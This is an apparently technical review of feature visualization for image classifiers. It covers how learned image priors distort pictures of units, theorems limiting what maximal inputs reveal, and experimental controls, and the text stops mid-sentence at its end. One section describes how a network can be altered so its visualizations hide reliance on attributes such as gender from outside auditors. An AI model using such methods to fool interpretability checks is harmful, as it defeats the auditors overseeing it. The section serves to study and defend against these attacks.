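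The generator may also turn an odd feature into a familiar object, which can hide a fault that someone needs to find. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, compared the 2016 generator with a prompt-steered diffusion model on the same CaffeNet classifier. The generator drew bees for "bee" and ostriches for "ostrich". The diffusion model drew flowers with no bee for "bee", a picture that emphasized legs for "ostrich", and dogs, snow and trees for "dog sled". Pennisi and colleagues conclude that CaffeNet relies on these cues, and that the generator may hide this because it can draw only images that resemble its training photographs.

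They may be right about the bees, but the pictures alone don't prove it. The diffusion model is also a learned prior, and its search may have reached flowers for reasons that have little to do with CaffeNet. A version of the method that had to use real words produced "a picture of flower cluster" for the "bee" output of a different classifier, which is some support, although it comes from the same method. A better test would be to show CaffeNet bees without flowers and flowers without bees. The 2016 generator doesn't always correct oddities either, since Nguyen and colleagues got it to draw cut-up and miscoloured objects for networks they had retrained on such images. The comparison does show that two methods with learned priors can give very different pictures of the same unit. CaffeNet was the same both times, so the difference must come from the priors and the search procedures.

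### Generators trained on a related network

A generator can also depend on the network it is supposed to help explain. The 2016 generator had learned to invert CaffeNet's fc6 layer, and Nguyen and colleagues then used it to visualize CaffeNet itself.

If the generator inverted fc6 perfectly, passing its image back through CaffeNet would return the code the image was generated from, so the search would amount to choosing fc6 activations directly. The generator would only render those activations as an image, and any detail that fc6 discards would have to come from what the generator had learned about photographs.

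The 2016 results fit this concern. The pictures were clearest when the network under study was CaffeNet itself, less clear for GoogLeNet, and least clear for a 50-layer ResNet, whose architecture is further from CaffeNet's. They stayed clear for an AlexNet trained on photographs of places, which suggests that the architecture matters more than the training photographs. Nguyen and colleagues also suggested that the pictures may be less clear for deeper networks because gradients travel less well through them. Either way, someone comparing these pictures could wrongly conclude that the ResNet had learned less coherent features. The 2019 survey lists such bias towards one network as an obstacle to comparing models.

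*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualizes features inside a diffusion model by starting the search from an image that the same model generated while the target feature was artificially turned up. The paper's reason is that the search tends to settle at the nearest interpretable peak, so a plausible starting image is enough to keep the result interpretable. But that also gives the starting image a lot of influence over the result. The starting image shows what the model draws when the feature is strong, including anything that usually appears with it, which is different from showing what activates the feature. The final picture may mix the two.

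### Why realistic errors are hard to notice

Errors from a strong prior are harder to spot than checkerboards and repeated fragments, which viewers know to discount because they look wrong. A lawn that the prior adds under a mower looks natural. As the two-feature example shows, this happens because the prior's errors always move the picture towards common combinations of features.

Any mixture of mower and grass splits into a part where both rise together and a part where one rises as the other falls. With a correlation of 0.8, $S$ multiplies the common part by 1.8 and the unusual part by 0.2. The weights (1, −0.5) split into

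$$0.25\,(1, 1) + 0.75\,(1, -1)$$

and the picture is

$$0.45\,(1, 1) + 0.15\,(1, -1) = (0.6,\ 0.3)$$

The unusual combination made up three quarters of the unit's weights but only a quarter of the picture. A viewer who already expects mowers to stand on grass will think the picture confirms this.

Checking the activation doesn't help much either. If a unit ignores grass, pictures with and without a lawn can activate it equally. *A Distributional View* gives an example using a feature of DINOv3, a recent vision network. The researchers guided a diffusion model by both the feature's activation and how well the image matched a fixed text prompt. Increasing the match with the prompt changed what the pictures showed considerably, while the activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7.

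Realism scores are misleading here because a learned prior forces pictures to resemble photographs, which inevitably raises their scores. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) left learned priors out of its benchmark for this reason.

Clarity ratings can also mislead, because a prior that supplies familiar context could raise them whether or not the unit responds to that context. *A Distributional View* reports ratings of how clearly each set of pictures conveyed a shared concept. For 100 features, people rated its diffusion-based pictures at 2.92 on a four-point scale, against 1.92 for MACO, Fel and colleagues' method. The average activations were similar, at 16.2 and 16.5.

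Fel and colleagues say that with a generator it is "impossible" to disentangle the network's contribution from the prior's, but later in the paper they call it difficult, as does *Sparks of Explainability* (2025). "Difficult" seems right, because in the two-feature example anyone who knew $S$ could recover the weights from the picture, as $w = \lambda S^{-1}x^*$. Nobody knows $S$ for a real generator, and an estimate would have to be very accurate. In the example, undoing the prior means dividing the unusual part of the picture by 0.2, which multiplies any error in that part by five.

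### The case for realistic priors

Weak priors also mislead, but by producing improbable pictures. An uncorrelated prior recovers the weights (1, −0.5), which represent a mower with less grass than average. If the correlated prior matches real photographs, this picture is only about a third as probable as the correlated prior's picture, (0.6, 0.3), scaled up to the same activation. With thousands of features, the gap can be far larger. *Feature Visualization* describes the noise from an unconstrained search as patterns "that don't occur in real life", which makes them a poor guide to the unit's behaviour on photographs. The article says that weak constraints avoid misleading correlations but have less connection to real use, and that strong constraints do the opposite.

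Weak priors have also become less effective as networks have changed. Fel and colleagues applied the 2017 recipe to a vision transformer, a newer kind of classifier, and found far more fine detail in the resulting images than in ImageNet photographs. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG, and they report that no number of random transformations fixes it in modern ones. *SALVE*, from 2025, still uses weak priors, combining random transformations with penalties on total variation and large pixel values.

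MACO's prior is much weaker than a generator's, though still not neutral. MACO fixes the strength of each spatial frequency, so the search can change only the phases, which determine where edges and shapes fall. The fixed strengths determine how similar pixels are, on average, at each distance from one another, but not whether mowers appear with grass. Fel and colleagues go too far when they call frequency penalties and random transformations faithful on the grounds that these depend only on the network under study. They note in the same paper that frequency penalties suppress genuine edges, so the resulting picture also depends on the penalty.

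Some researchers would prefer $Sw$ to $w$. If $S$ is the covariance matrix of the data, then $Sw$ gives the covariance between each feature and the unit's activation. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) calls this the linear activation pattern and attributes it to Haufe and colleagues, who argued in 2014 that weights are hard to interpret. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example. Suppose blood pressure is related to a disease and age is not, but blood pressure also rises with age. A good model may subtract the effect of age, and so give weight to age even though it is unrelated to the disease. Lighting could play the same role in images. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) shows that the direction of a linear model's weights depends largely on the distractions they have to cancel.

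The weights $w$ describe how editing an image would change the activation, while the pattern $Sw$ describes what a photograph probably contains when the unit is active. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), the two coincide only when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

The pattern can depend only on the data and not on the model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) considers linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to separate two classes. Its weights are $S^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, where $S$ is the covariance matrix and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the class averages. Multiplying the weights by $S$ gives the pattern $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, which anyone could compute from the data without looking at the classifier.

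*A Distributional View* openly adopts the question about realistic images. It looks for the distribution of images that stays as close as possible to natural images while reaching a chosen average activation. The solution is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)}$$

where a larger $\beta$ demands more activation. The researchers sample from this distribution instead of looking for its peak, because in high dimensions the single best image can be very unlike the typical ones. Sampling doesn't remove the grass, though. With the linear unit and the bell-curve prior, the average image under $q$ is $\beta S w$, which has the same proportions as before. Under this question the grass is no error, since photographs that activate the unit do tend to contain grass. The paper says that its explanations are relative to the chosen reference images, and that a natural-image prior can miss evidence that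 matters to the model but does not look natural.

A strong prior is legitimate if researchers state what the visualization is meant to show and which images count as realistic. For a visualization of a mower on a lawn, "a typical ImageNet scene that activates this unit" would be a fair caption, but "what this unit detects" would not. Even the fair caption holds only for images like those used to build the prior. The unit could respond just as strongly to catalogue photographs of mowers against a white background, which contain no grass.

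## What the strongest input can and cannot tell about a unit

Suppose a search that used no image prior found the exact input that activates a unit most. Geirhos and colleagues asked how well someone could use this picture to predict the unit's responses to other images. They proved that, for most kinds of unit, the picture guarantees almost nothing about those responses.

They treat a unit as a function $f$. It takes an input $x$, which is a list of $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. Their ideal visualization is more generous than the usual one, because it includes the input with the lowest activation as well as the one with the highest, and both activations:

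$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\ x_{\max},\ f_{\min},\ f_{\max})$$

A decoder $D$ is any rule that turns these four items into a prediction of $f(x)$ for every possible $x$. It could be a program, or a person looking at the two pictures. The proofs hold no matter how the decoder works. Its score in the proofs is its largest error over all inputs, $\lVert f - D(\Phi(f)) \rVert_\infty$.

### Two units with the same visualization

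Take images with only two pixels, and two units:

$$f(x) = 0.9\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2, \qquad g(x) = 0.1\,x_1 + 0.9\,x_2$$

Both units have their lowest activation, 0, at $(0,0)$ and their highest, 1, at $(1,1)$, so their visualizations are identical. At $(1,0)$, however, $f$ gives 0.9 and $g$ gives 0.1. A decoder receives the same four items for both units, so it has to make the same prediction for both. Its prediction at $(1,0)$ will therefore be off by at least 0.4 for one of them.

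The problem gets worse with more pixels. The strongest input for a linear unit sets every pixel with a positive weight to 1 and every pixel with a negative weight to 0. The picture shows the sign of each weight, and $f_{\max} - f_{\min}$ gives the sum of their absolute values, but the visualization doesn't show how that sum is divided among the pixels. A unit that depends almost entirely on one corner of the image can have the same visualization as a unit that depends equally on every pixel.

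The published proof for linear units includes the mistaken claim that the visualization always determines a two-pixel linear unit whose lowest activation is at $(0,0)$, but $f$ and $g$ are a counterexample. The paper's conclusion that a visualization can't guarantee good predictions for linear units still holds, and it applies to more of them than stated in the proof.

### The theorems

Proposition 1 says that some prediction is always possible. The decoder can answer with the midpoint $(f_{\max}+f_{\min})/2$ for every input, and since the activation never leaves the range between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$,

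$$\lVert f - D(\Phi(f)) \rVert_\infty \le \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

This decoder uses the two activations and ignores both pictures. Theorem 1 says that for several broad classes of function, including neural networks, no decoder can promise anything better. For every decoder $D$ and every unit $f$ in the class, the class contains a unit $f'$ with $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$ and

$$\lVert f' - D(\Phi(f')) \rVert_\infty \ge \frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}$$

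 The proof needs only two simple units, each of which takes a single pixel. Both have their lowest activation at $x=0$ and their highest at $x=1$. The first stays at 0 until $x = \tfrac12$ and then climbs in a straight line to 1. The second climbs to 1 by $x=\tfrac12$ and stays there. At $x=\tfrac12$ their activations are 0 and 1, so any single prediction misses one of them by at least half the range. (Along the flat stretches the extremes are tied. Tilting those stretches very slightly breaks the ties and barely changes the bound.)

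Theorem 2 asks for less: is $f(x)$ closer to the highest activation or to the lowest? Write $m$ for the midpoint of the range, and $\mathbf{1}_{f>m}$ for the function that equals 1 where $f(x)>m$ and 0 elsewhere. For every decoder and every non-constant unit in these classes, there is again a unit $f'$ with the same visualization and

$$\lVert \mathbf{1}_{f'>m} - \mathbf{1}_{D(\Phi(f'))>m} \rVert_\infty \ge 1$$

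so the decoder puts at least one input on the wrong side. The paper prints this formula with a different norm, one that averages over inputs, but its proof uses the largest error. One wrong input may sound harmless. In the one-pixel pair, though, the two units fall on opposite sides of the midpoint for every input between ¼ and ¾, so a decoder gets at least a quarter of all inputs wrong for one of them. If the first unit climbs only just before $x=1$ and the second climbs right after $x=0$, that share approaches one half, which is no better than tossing a coin.

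Neither theorem implies that every unit is unpredictable. A decoder may happen to be right about $f$, but it is then wrong about some $f'$ that it cannot distinguish from $f$.

### What would have to be known in advance

Geirhos and colleagues then added assumptions about the unit to see which would help. In the table, "predict" means to predict either exactly or to within any chosen error, since the answers are the same in both cases.

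| Assumption about the unit | Predict the activation? | Tell whether it is nearer the highest or the lowest? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| The network minimizes its expected error on some data | No | No |
| Its activation changes at no more than a known rate $L$ | No | Only for small $L$ |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It is monotonic: brighter pixels never lower it, or never raise it | No | No |
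| It is convex: it never rises above a straight line between two of its points | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with two or more pixels | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one pixel | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The one-pixel linear unit is predictable because two points determine a line.

The third row covers networks trained on any data, however unrealistic. To make the misleading units count as trained, the proof draws inputs uniformly from all possible pixel grids, nearly all of which are static, and labels them so that the desired function is the best answer. Nobody trains an image classifier on such data, so this row doesn't settle what happens after training on photographs.

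Convexity hardly helps a decoder, although the published bound for convex units is a quarter of the range instead of half. Suppose one convex unit rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, and another stays at 0 until $x=0.9$ and then climbs to 1. At $x=0.9$ they differ by 0.9, so the decoder's prediction for one of them is off by at least 0.45.

The exception for small $L$ is real but out of reach for ordinary networks. The general bound applies whenever

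$$2\,(f_{\max}-f_{\min}) \le L\,\lVert x_{\max}-x_{\min}\rVert_\infty$$

where the last factor is the largest difference in any one pixel. If some pixel goes from black to white between the two pictures, that factor is 1, and escaping the bound requires $L$ to be less than twice the unit's range. No change that keeps every pixel within half the brightness scale could then take the unit from its lowest activation to its highest. Adversarial examples show that ordinary networks are nowhere near this smooth.

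For linear units, an image prior can help. Subtracting $\tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2$ makes the picture show the weights, as the uncorrelated prior did in the mower example, so $f$ and $g$ get different pictures. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularization could make linear units predictable in this way. It works because the decoder is given both the penalty and the fact that the unit is linear. It doesn't extend to nonlinear units, because two of them can share a penalized peak and differ everywhere else.

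### How far this applies to trained units

The theorems are worst-case results. They rule out a guarantee that covers every unit in a class, but they don't measure how often a trained network contains a misleading unit. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions, which training could plausibly produce, but leave open how likely that is. The answer depends on which functions training on realistic data tends to find.

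Averaging over images would not weaken the result. One unit could have its lowest activation on every photograph and another its highest, with exceptions only in tiny regions around the two extreme inputs. The two units can share a visualization, and any decoder's average error over photographs is at least half the activation range for one of them. The result might well be weaker if averaged over units, because a unit that gives the same activation for every photograph is useless to a classifier, and there is little reason to expect training to produce one.

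This also explains how people can predict a unit's response better than chance, as some experiments have found. Geirhos and colleagues say that an observer who does well on $f$ must do badly on some $f'$. That is true within the class of functions, but it doesn't reduce the observer's accuracy on trained networks if $f'$ never occurs in one.

They did run one test on trained units. If simpler functions are easier to interpret, people should do better on units that behave more linearly. For 84 units of GoogLeNet, they started the search from strongly activating photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps. People tended to do better on units whose gradient changed direction less in the first few steps (a rank correlation of −0.36). The correlation weakened when they included more steps, and a second measure, how far the whole search strayed from a straight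 line, showed almost no correlation with performance (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary, which seems right given these mixed results.

Stronger evidence that a trained unit's top inputs are a poor guide to the rest comes from *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024). The study set each channel of a ResNet-50 classifier to zero, one at a time, and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on ImageNet validation photographs. On average, the 100 photographs that activated a channel most, 0.2 percent of the set, accounted for about 1.5 percent of the channel's total effect. Each of these photographs therefore mattered, on average, more than seven times as much as a typical one, but the top tenth of photographs together still accounted for just 31 percent of the effect.

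A neuron's weaker activations can mean something different from its strongest ones. Neuron 136, in a late layer, responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a perfect picture of its strongest input could show a ski slope and nothing dog-like. Neuron 140 responded to birds at every level of activation, although the kinds of bird changed with the level. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) likewise criticize explanations based only on the highest activations as incomplete, and describe several activation ranges instead.

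### Which additions escape the proof

Researchers rarely rely on only the single highest and lowest inputs. *Feature Visualization* says that optimization generally gives one extremely positive example, and perhaps a very negative one, whereas a dataset shows examples across the whole range of activations.

The proof still applies when diverse synthesized images are added, because two units made of linear pieces can share ten peaks and still behave differently close to them. It also applies to the top dataset examples, which are also a short list of inputs. According to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, if every photograph above a cutoff is chosen instead, the photographs chosen for rare features tend to lie only just above the cutoff, and moving it slightly can replace many of them.

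The distribution $q$ that the paper samples from instead would escape if anyone could have all of it. Someone who also knew the natural-image distribution $p$ and the setting $\beta$ could solve for the activation:

$$a(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} + \text{constant}$$

In practice a viewer sees a handful of images sampled from $q$, and a handful of images is again compatible with many units.

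Measured activations on randomly chosen photographs are more useful, though they support a different claim, about how often a visualization predicts the unit's response. Suppose someone uses a visualization to guess whether each of 1,000 new photographs, chosen at random, will activate the unit above or below its midpoint, and then checks. With at least 95 percent confidence, the share of correct guesses will be within about 4 percentage points of the true share for such photographs, without any assumption about the unit. The measurements would also immediately distinguish a unit that is low on every photograph from one that is high on every photograph. However, no finite sample can rule out an unexpected activation on an unseen input.

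The result holds only for the kind of images sampled. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) gives an example from a language model. In one dataset, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 suggested that it encoded song titles. For the same neuron in the same model, the top sentences from Wikipedia were unrelated in meaning to song titles, and those from a collection of books suggested a third interpretation.

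The theorems limit what a researcher can learn from the pictures. A researcher who has the network can also study its weights, or run it on any input to measure $f(x)$ directly instead of inferring it from the pictures.

### Outside audits and exploratory use

An outside auditor has a further problem, because someone can alter a network so that its visualizations change while its behaviour on natural images hardly does. Geirhos and colleagues have shown this, as have *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2025) and *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2026).

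A company might do this to hide its model's reliance on a protected attribute, such as gender, if the model works less well without it. Geirhos and colleagues therefore conclude that feature visualization is not a reliable auditing tool for a third party, such as a regulator, that did not train the network. Dataset examples don't solve the problem, because Nanfack and colleagues changed both those and the synthesized images at once, with a loss of accuracy below 1 percent. Bareeva and colleagues propose a defence and report that it is effective, but Geirhos and colleagues expect any specific defence to prompt a revised attack.

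An auditor can do better by choosing images and testing how the network responds to them. The alterations leave behaviour on natural images almost intact, so a model that relies on gender should still respond differently to photographs that differ mainly in gender. Visualizations can suggest what to test, but the test is still needed when they look clean.

For networks that nobody has tampered with, Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise using feature visualization to explore, not to confirm, and always combining it with other methods. They also want developers of new visualization methods to check whether the images activate the network's layers as photographs do. *Sparks of Explainability*, which includes a visualization method of its own, also recommends using feature visualization alongside other tools. Geirhos and colleagues see two routes to stronger guarantees: abandoning activation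 maximization, or building networks that are more structured, for example more linear.

The two-pixel units illustrate the different roles of exploration and confirmation. The picture $(1,1)$ correctly suggests that both pixels raise the activation, but it doesn't show which pixel matters more. We can find that out by running the unit once on $(1,0)$.

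## Experiments that separate the network's contribution from the prior's

Changing either the network or the prior while keeping the other fixed can show which one a visual feature came from. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues worried that their generator's realistic pictures might reflect the prior more than the unit, so they trained networks on unrealistic images and visualized those networks with the same generator.

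### The 2016 controls

They trained three networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 2,000 classes. Half of the classes contained ordinary ImageNet photographs and half contained altered ones. To make the altered ones, they cut each photograph into quarters and rejoined them in random order for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the photographs for the third.

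The generator had learned only from ordinary photographs. It often produced whole objects with sharp detail and natural colours for the ordinary classes, but cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail for the altered ones. Each comparison used the same generator and network for both kinds of class, so the differences had to come from what the class outputs had learned. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues suggest using such visualizations to find bugs. If a programming error swaps the colour channels before images reach a classifier, accuracy scores may not reveal it, but the visualizations would have the wrong colours.

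Nguyen and colleagues also tested how the generator arranges an object. Its pictures for some classes, such as "school bus", never showed the whole object in a standard view. Only 2 percent of the school bus training photographs had such a view, compared with 31 percent for "table lamp", whose generated pictures did show whole lamps. The researchers moved the standard views from five of the classes with incomplete pictures into separate new classes and trained another network. Pictures for the new classes showed entire buses and a terrier standing on its feet, which suggests that the earlier fragments reflected the training photographs and not a weakness of the generator.

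They also visualized a network every 10,000 steps during its training. The early pictures for "swimming trunks" showed people against a blue ocean, and by about 300,000 steps they showed the clothing. The generator was the same throughout, so this change came from the network. Two other networks, trained on 10 and 25 percent of ImageNet, classified only 20.2 and 31.5 percent of validation photographs correctly, compared with 57.4 percent for a well-trained network. The pictures from these two networks were worse but still recognizable. The team concluded that the generator was not overly specialized to well-trained networks. The result could also mean that the generator makes a poor network's features look better than they are.

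The generator also produced clear pictures for an AlexNet trained on scenes, but its pictures were less sharp for GoogLeNet, ResNet, and a network that sorts video frames into 101 human activities. The video network had a heavily modified architecture and had learned from a different kind of image, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference made its pictures less sharp.

For hidden units of the scene network, the pictures mostly agreed with the results of an independent method. Researchers covered parts of real photographs to find the regions that mattered to each unit, and people then labelled those regions. For one unit that responded to television screens, the generator also drew people on the screens. The 2016 team counted this as extra information about the unit. But photographs of televisions often show people on the screen, so the people may have come from the generator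 rather than the unit. Comparing the unit's responses to blank screens and to screens with people would have settled the question.

### Why added objects remained untested

The altered classes tested whether the generator could draw something unusual when the unit responded strongly to it. Success on that test is little evidence about the lawn under a mower, because the unit may not respond to grass at all, in which case the prior determines whether grass appears.

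The design also made the test easier than it looks. A network trained to distinguish ordinary cardoons from blurred ones can use only the blur, so training forces its outputs to respond to blur. The same is true of swapped colours and rejoined quarters. Under these conditions, a picture should show the altered property even with a strong prior. An ordinary CaffeNet is not trained to distinguish whole objects from cut-up ones, so its outputs may be much less sensitive to layout than those of the specially trained network.

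To test whether the prior adds objects, an experimenter could train a classifier on lawn mowers pasted onto random backgrounds, so that grass carries no information about the class. They would check on new images that adding or removing grass does not affect the "lawn mower" output, then visualize it with a generator trained on ordinary photographs. Any lawn in the visualizations would have come from the prior. The 2016 experiments did not include such a case. Splitting the school bus class didn't provide one either, because the network and the generator had both learned from ImageNet and therefore from the same combinations of objects and backgrounds.

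### Turning a picture into a prediction

The captioning case from the 2019 survey shows how to resolve this kind of doubt without knowing anything about the prior. The images synthesized for "A bird is sitting on a branch" contained branches but no birds. Either the captioning network, LRCN, produced captions with birds whenever an image contained a branch, or the generator failed to draw the bird.

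If the branch is enough, the caption of a real photograph should still mention a bird after the bird is removed. The researchers tried this on a photograph from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and the caption still mentioned a bird.

The prediction could easily have failed, and testing it did not require judging how convincing the synthesized pictures were. But the test only shows that the bird was unnecessary in one photograph. A photograph of a bird without a branch would show whether birds affect the caption at all, and a few hundred photographs of bare branches would show how common the error is. The test also doesn't show which part of LRCN causes the error. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that either its image part or its language part may have learned to associate birds with branches.

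They used the same approach on a version of LRCN that classifies videos. The 160-frame videos they synthesized for it had no continuity between frames. The lack of continuity alone proved little, because an image generator does nothing to make neighbouring frames match. They then shuffled the frames of real videos and found that the network's classifications hardly changed, which confirmed that it ignored the order of the frames.

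### Four controls

Tests on photographs show whether the unit responds to an element of a synthesized picture. Four controls can help show where that element came from.

A researcher can replace the network's trained weights with random ones and make the pictures again. An element that still appears can't reflect anything the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues used this control in 2018 on saliency maps, a kind of attribution heatmap. However, a method can pass this test and still be unfaithful, since almost any search that follows the unit's gradient will produce a different picture when the weights change. The correlated prior in the mower example would pass and still add grass. Visualizing many units with random weights and recording which elements appear together would be more informative. In the mower example, if the weights on mower and grass are independent and equally variable,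 the amounts of mower and grass in the pictures have a correlation of 0.98, which can only come from the prior.

Another control is to run the prior without the activation term, from the same starting point and for the same number of steps. Whatever appears came from the prior or the starting point. This control misses context that the prior adds only alongside a particular object. In the mower example, the prior alone returns the average image, with no extra grass, even though it adds grass to any picture with a mower in it. A better baseline is to have the generator draw mowers without the network under study, for instance from a text prompt, and count how often grass appears. If grass appears equally often in the visualizations, they provide no evidence that the unit responds to it. If it appears less often, grass may even lower the activation.

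Visualizing the same unit with a second prior can show how much the picture depends on the first. Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because two generators trained on web photographs have probably both learned to generate mowers on grass. The best second prior would lack the suspected association, for example a generator trained on catalogue photographs with white backgrounds.

Nguyen and colleagues compared priors in this way when they chose their generator. They visualized the same CaffeNet outputs with generators trained to invert different layers. Generators for two convolutional layers gave repeated fragments, while generators for two later, fully connected layers gave whole objects. Because the outputs were the same each time, the choice of generator determined whether an object's overall structure appeared. The team took the whole objects as evidence that CaffeNet's outputs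 capture that structure. Their cut-up images suggest that an output can respond to layout, but they don't show how strongly CaffeNet's own outputs do.

The fourth control is to remove the depicted elements one at a time and measure the activation again each time. Of the four, only this one tests elements separately, and it also works on photographs. Any edit can disturb a network, so the experimenter should also remove an irrelevant area of the same size and compare the two drops in activation.

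### How diffusion methods search

Recent methods have mostly replaced the 2016 generator with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It makes a new image by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each step, usually guided by a text prompt. These methods freeze the diffusion model and search for inputs that make it produce images that activate the chosen unit.

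*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) gives the search the most freedom. It adjusts the starting noise and, separately for each denoising step, the numerical form of the prompt. The search can therefore reach images that no written prompt describes, but it could also find patterns that activate the classifier and mean nothing to people. To discourage such patterns, the method averages its objective over random crops of the image with noise added.

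DiffExplainer, by Pennisi and colleagues, adjusts only a short part of the prompt, in the simplest case a single artificial "word" made of numbers. Each step of the search starts from new noise, so this word has to work for many different images.

*DEXTER* builds its prompts from real words. BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, completes a sentence, and Stable Diffusion generates an image from it. The search adjusts a string of numbers placed before the sentence, which changes the words BERT chooses. A language model then writes a report from captions of the images. The paper describes the method as data-free and the reports as reflecting only the classifier's internal representations. The method doesn't use the classifier's training data, but BERT, Stable Diffusion and the captioning model all learned from their own data, and any of them could influence the report.

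None of these papers describes a randomized-network control in its main text. For each of the other three controls, the table lists the closest match in each paper. It also covers *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, which visualizes features inside a diffusion model. A dash means the main text describes nothing comparable.

| Study | Prior without the unit | Second prior | Changing an element |
|---|---|---|---|
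| Augustin and colleagues | Images from a text prompt alone | A pixel-based search on the same units | Backgrounds altered in real photographs |
| Pennisi and colleagues | – | The 2016 generator and two older methods | – |
| *DEXTER* | Images from the class name alone | DiffExplainer's prompts | Suspected cues added to the prompt |
| *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* | The starting images | Different starts and penalties | – |

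### What the diffusion controls found

Augustin and colleagues visualized four neurons in the last layer of an ImageNet classifier that all responded to some kind of water. For two of the neurons, the best prompt they found without a search was "water", but the resulting images activated the neurons much less than the training photographs that activated them most. After the search, the images activated them more than any training photograph did, so the search had added something the neurons respond to. Each neuron responded only weakly to the images made for the other three, which suggests that the differences between the images reflect real differences between the neurons.

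However, a vision-language model first listed the objects in the five training photographs that activated the neuron most, and the search started from whichever object worked best as a prompt. So if the finished picture resembles the dataset examples, that does not independently confirm that it is right.

*DEXTER* provides a numerical baseline. For each of 30 ImageNet classes, it generated 100 images from several kinds of prompt. People had judged that the classifier relied on core features, which belong to the object, for 15 of the classes and on spurious features, which merely accompany the object, for the other 15. Each score appears to be the number of images out of 100 that the classifier recognized as the class.

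| Prompt | Classes with core features | Classes with spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 86.40 | 43.06 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 78.53 | 41.20 |
| DiffExplainer's prompt | 47.66 | 33.20 |
| DEXTER's prompt | 87.86 | 63.00 |

With core features, the search gained only 1.5 points over the class name. Stable Diffusion could draw an acceptable object without information from the classifier, so a high score in this group is almost no evidence about what the search found. The 20-point gain with spurious features is more interesting, but the scores varied so much between classes that it is only about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two sets as independent. Comparing the prompts class by class might give a clearer result.

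DiffExplainer's low scores may come from a less successful search rather than less faithful pictures. *DEXTER* removed an extra training signal that reinforces promising words, and its average score fell from 75.43 to 11.83 with the same classifier and diffusion model. Comparing two methods therefore tests their searches as well as their priors.

This also applies to the comparison by Pennisi and colleagues in which DiffExplainer drew flowers for CaffeNet's "bee" output and the 2016 generator drew bees. They report a similar contrast for "flagpole", where DiffExplainer drew the American flag. They see the missing objects as biases of CaffeNet, but they also mention that DiffExplainer is unstable and that some starting seeds lead to unclear images. Beginning the prompt with "A texture of" or "A shape of" produced quite different pictures for the same class and unit. The prefix works as a prior,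 so the researcher's choice of prefix partly determines what each picture shows.

Pennisi and colleagues also checked their pictures against human labels. For each of 90 classes, people had labelled the classifier's five most important features as core or spurious. DiffExplainer made a picture for each feature and classified the feature as core if the object filled enough of the picture. For animals and other animate classes, this agreed with the labels more than 80 percent of the time when all five features had the same label. Agreement fell to about 50 percent for classes with both core and spurious features, where the method had to tell features of the same class apart. Pennisi and colleagues blame the quality of the labels, which may be right, since the labels are human judgements. Their objective may also have contributed. It rewarded the class output as well as the feature, so an object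 could appear in the picture because of the class even if the feature did not respond to it.

### Changing the suspected cause

The most direct evidence in these studies comes from edits to real photographs. Augustin and colleagues examined a neuron that other researchers had labelled as a spurious feature of the class "fiddler crab". They found inputs that made the diffusion model reproduce a real photograph of a crab, then searched for nearby images that raised or lowered the neuron's activation, with a penalty for changing the crab. Raising the activation made the background sandier, and lowering it removed the sand. The classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly, although the crab itself hardly changed. They found the same for dry grass and the class "prairie chicken".

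The search could have changed the background in many other ways, so the change to the sand is informative. The diffusion model may still have altered something else that usually accompanies sand, such as the lighting. A hand-made edit that replaced only the sand would rule this out. Another of their experiments shows that a classifier may need very little of an object to assign its label. Starting from images of a fireboat and an alligator, they maximized a direction in activation space associated with "great white shark". The surface of the water changed, and the classifier labelled both images as sharks, although the boat and the alligator were still visible and no part of a shark had appeared.

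*DIG-IN* also contains a close parallel to the captioning case. Augustin and colleagues searched for images that a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, assigned to a class while a standard ImageNet classifier did not. For "waffle iron" they got waffles, and for "steel arch bridge" they got stone bridges. They then found real photographs of the same things in a large web collection, and CLIP made the same mistakes. Stone bridges belong to the ImageNet class "viaduct", and CLIP labelled 14 percent of the viaducts in ImageNet's validation set as steel arch bridges. Because the errors also occur on real photographs, the evidence for them doesn't depend on the diffusion model used to find them.

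*DEXTER* added the most prominent visual cue from each written report to the image prompt, and the classifier's activation rose. This supports the reports, but less directly than editing a photograph would, because Stable Diffusion may also draw things that usually accompany the cue. *DEXTER* also tried misleading words in the initial prompt, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and reports that the search still recovered features of the right class. This is useful evidence that the final image does not simply reflect the initial prompt.

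### Starting from a steered image

The start matters much more in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, because there the diffusion model is both the network under study and the source of the starting image. The units are directions that a sparse autoencoder found in one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The method has four steps:

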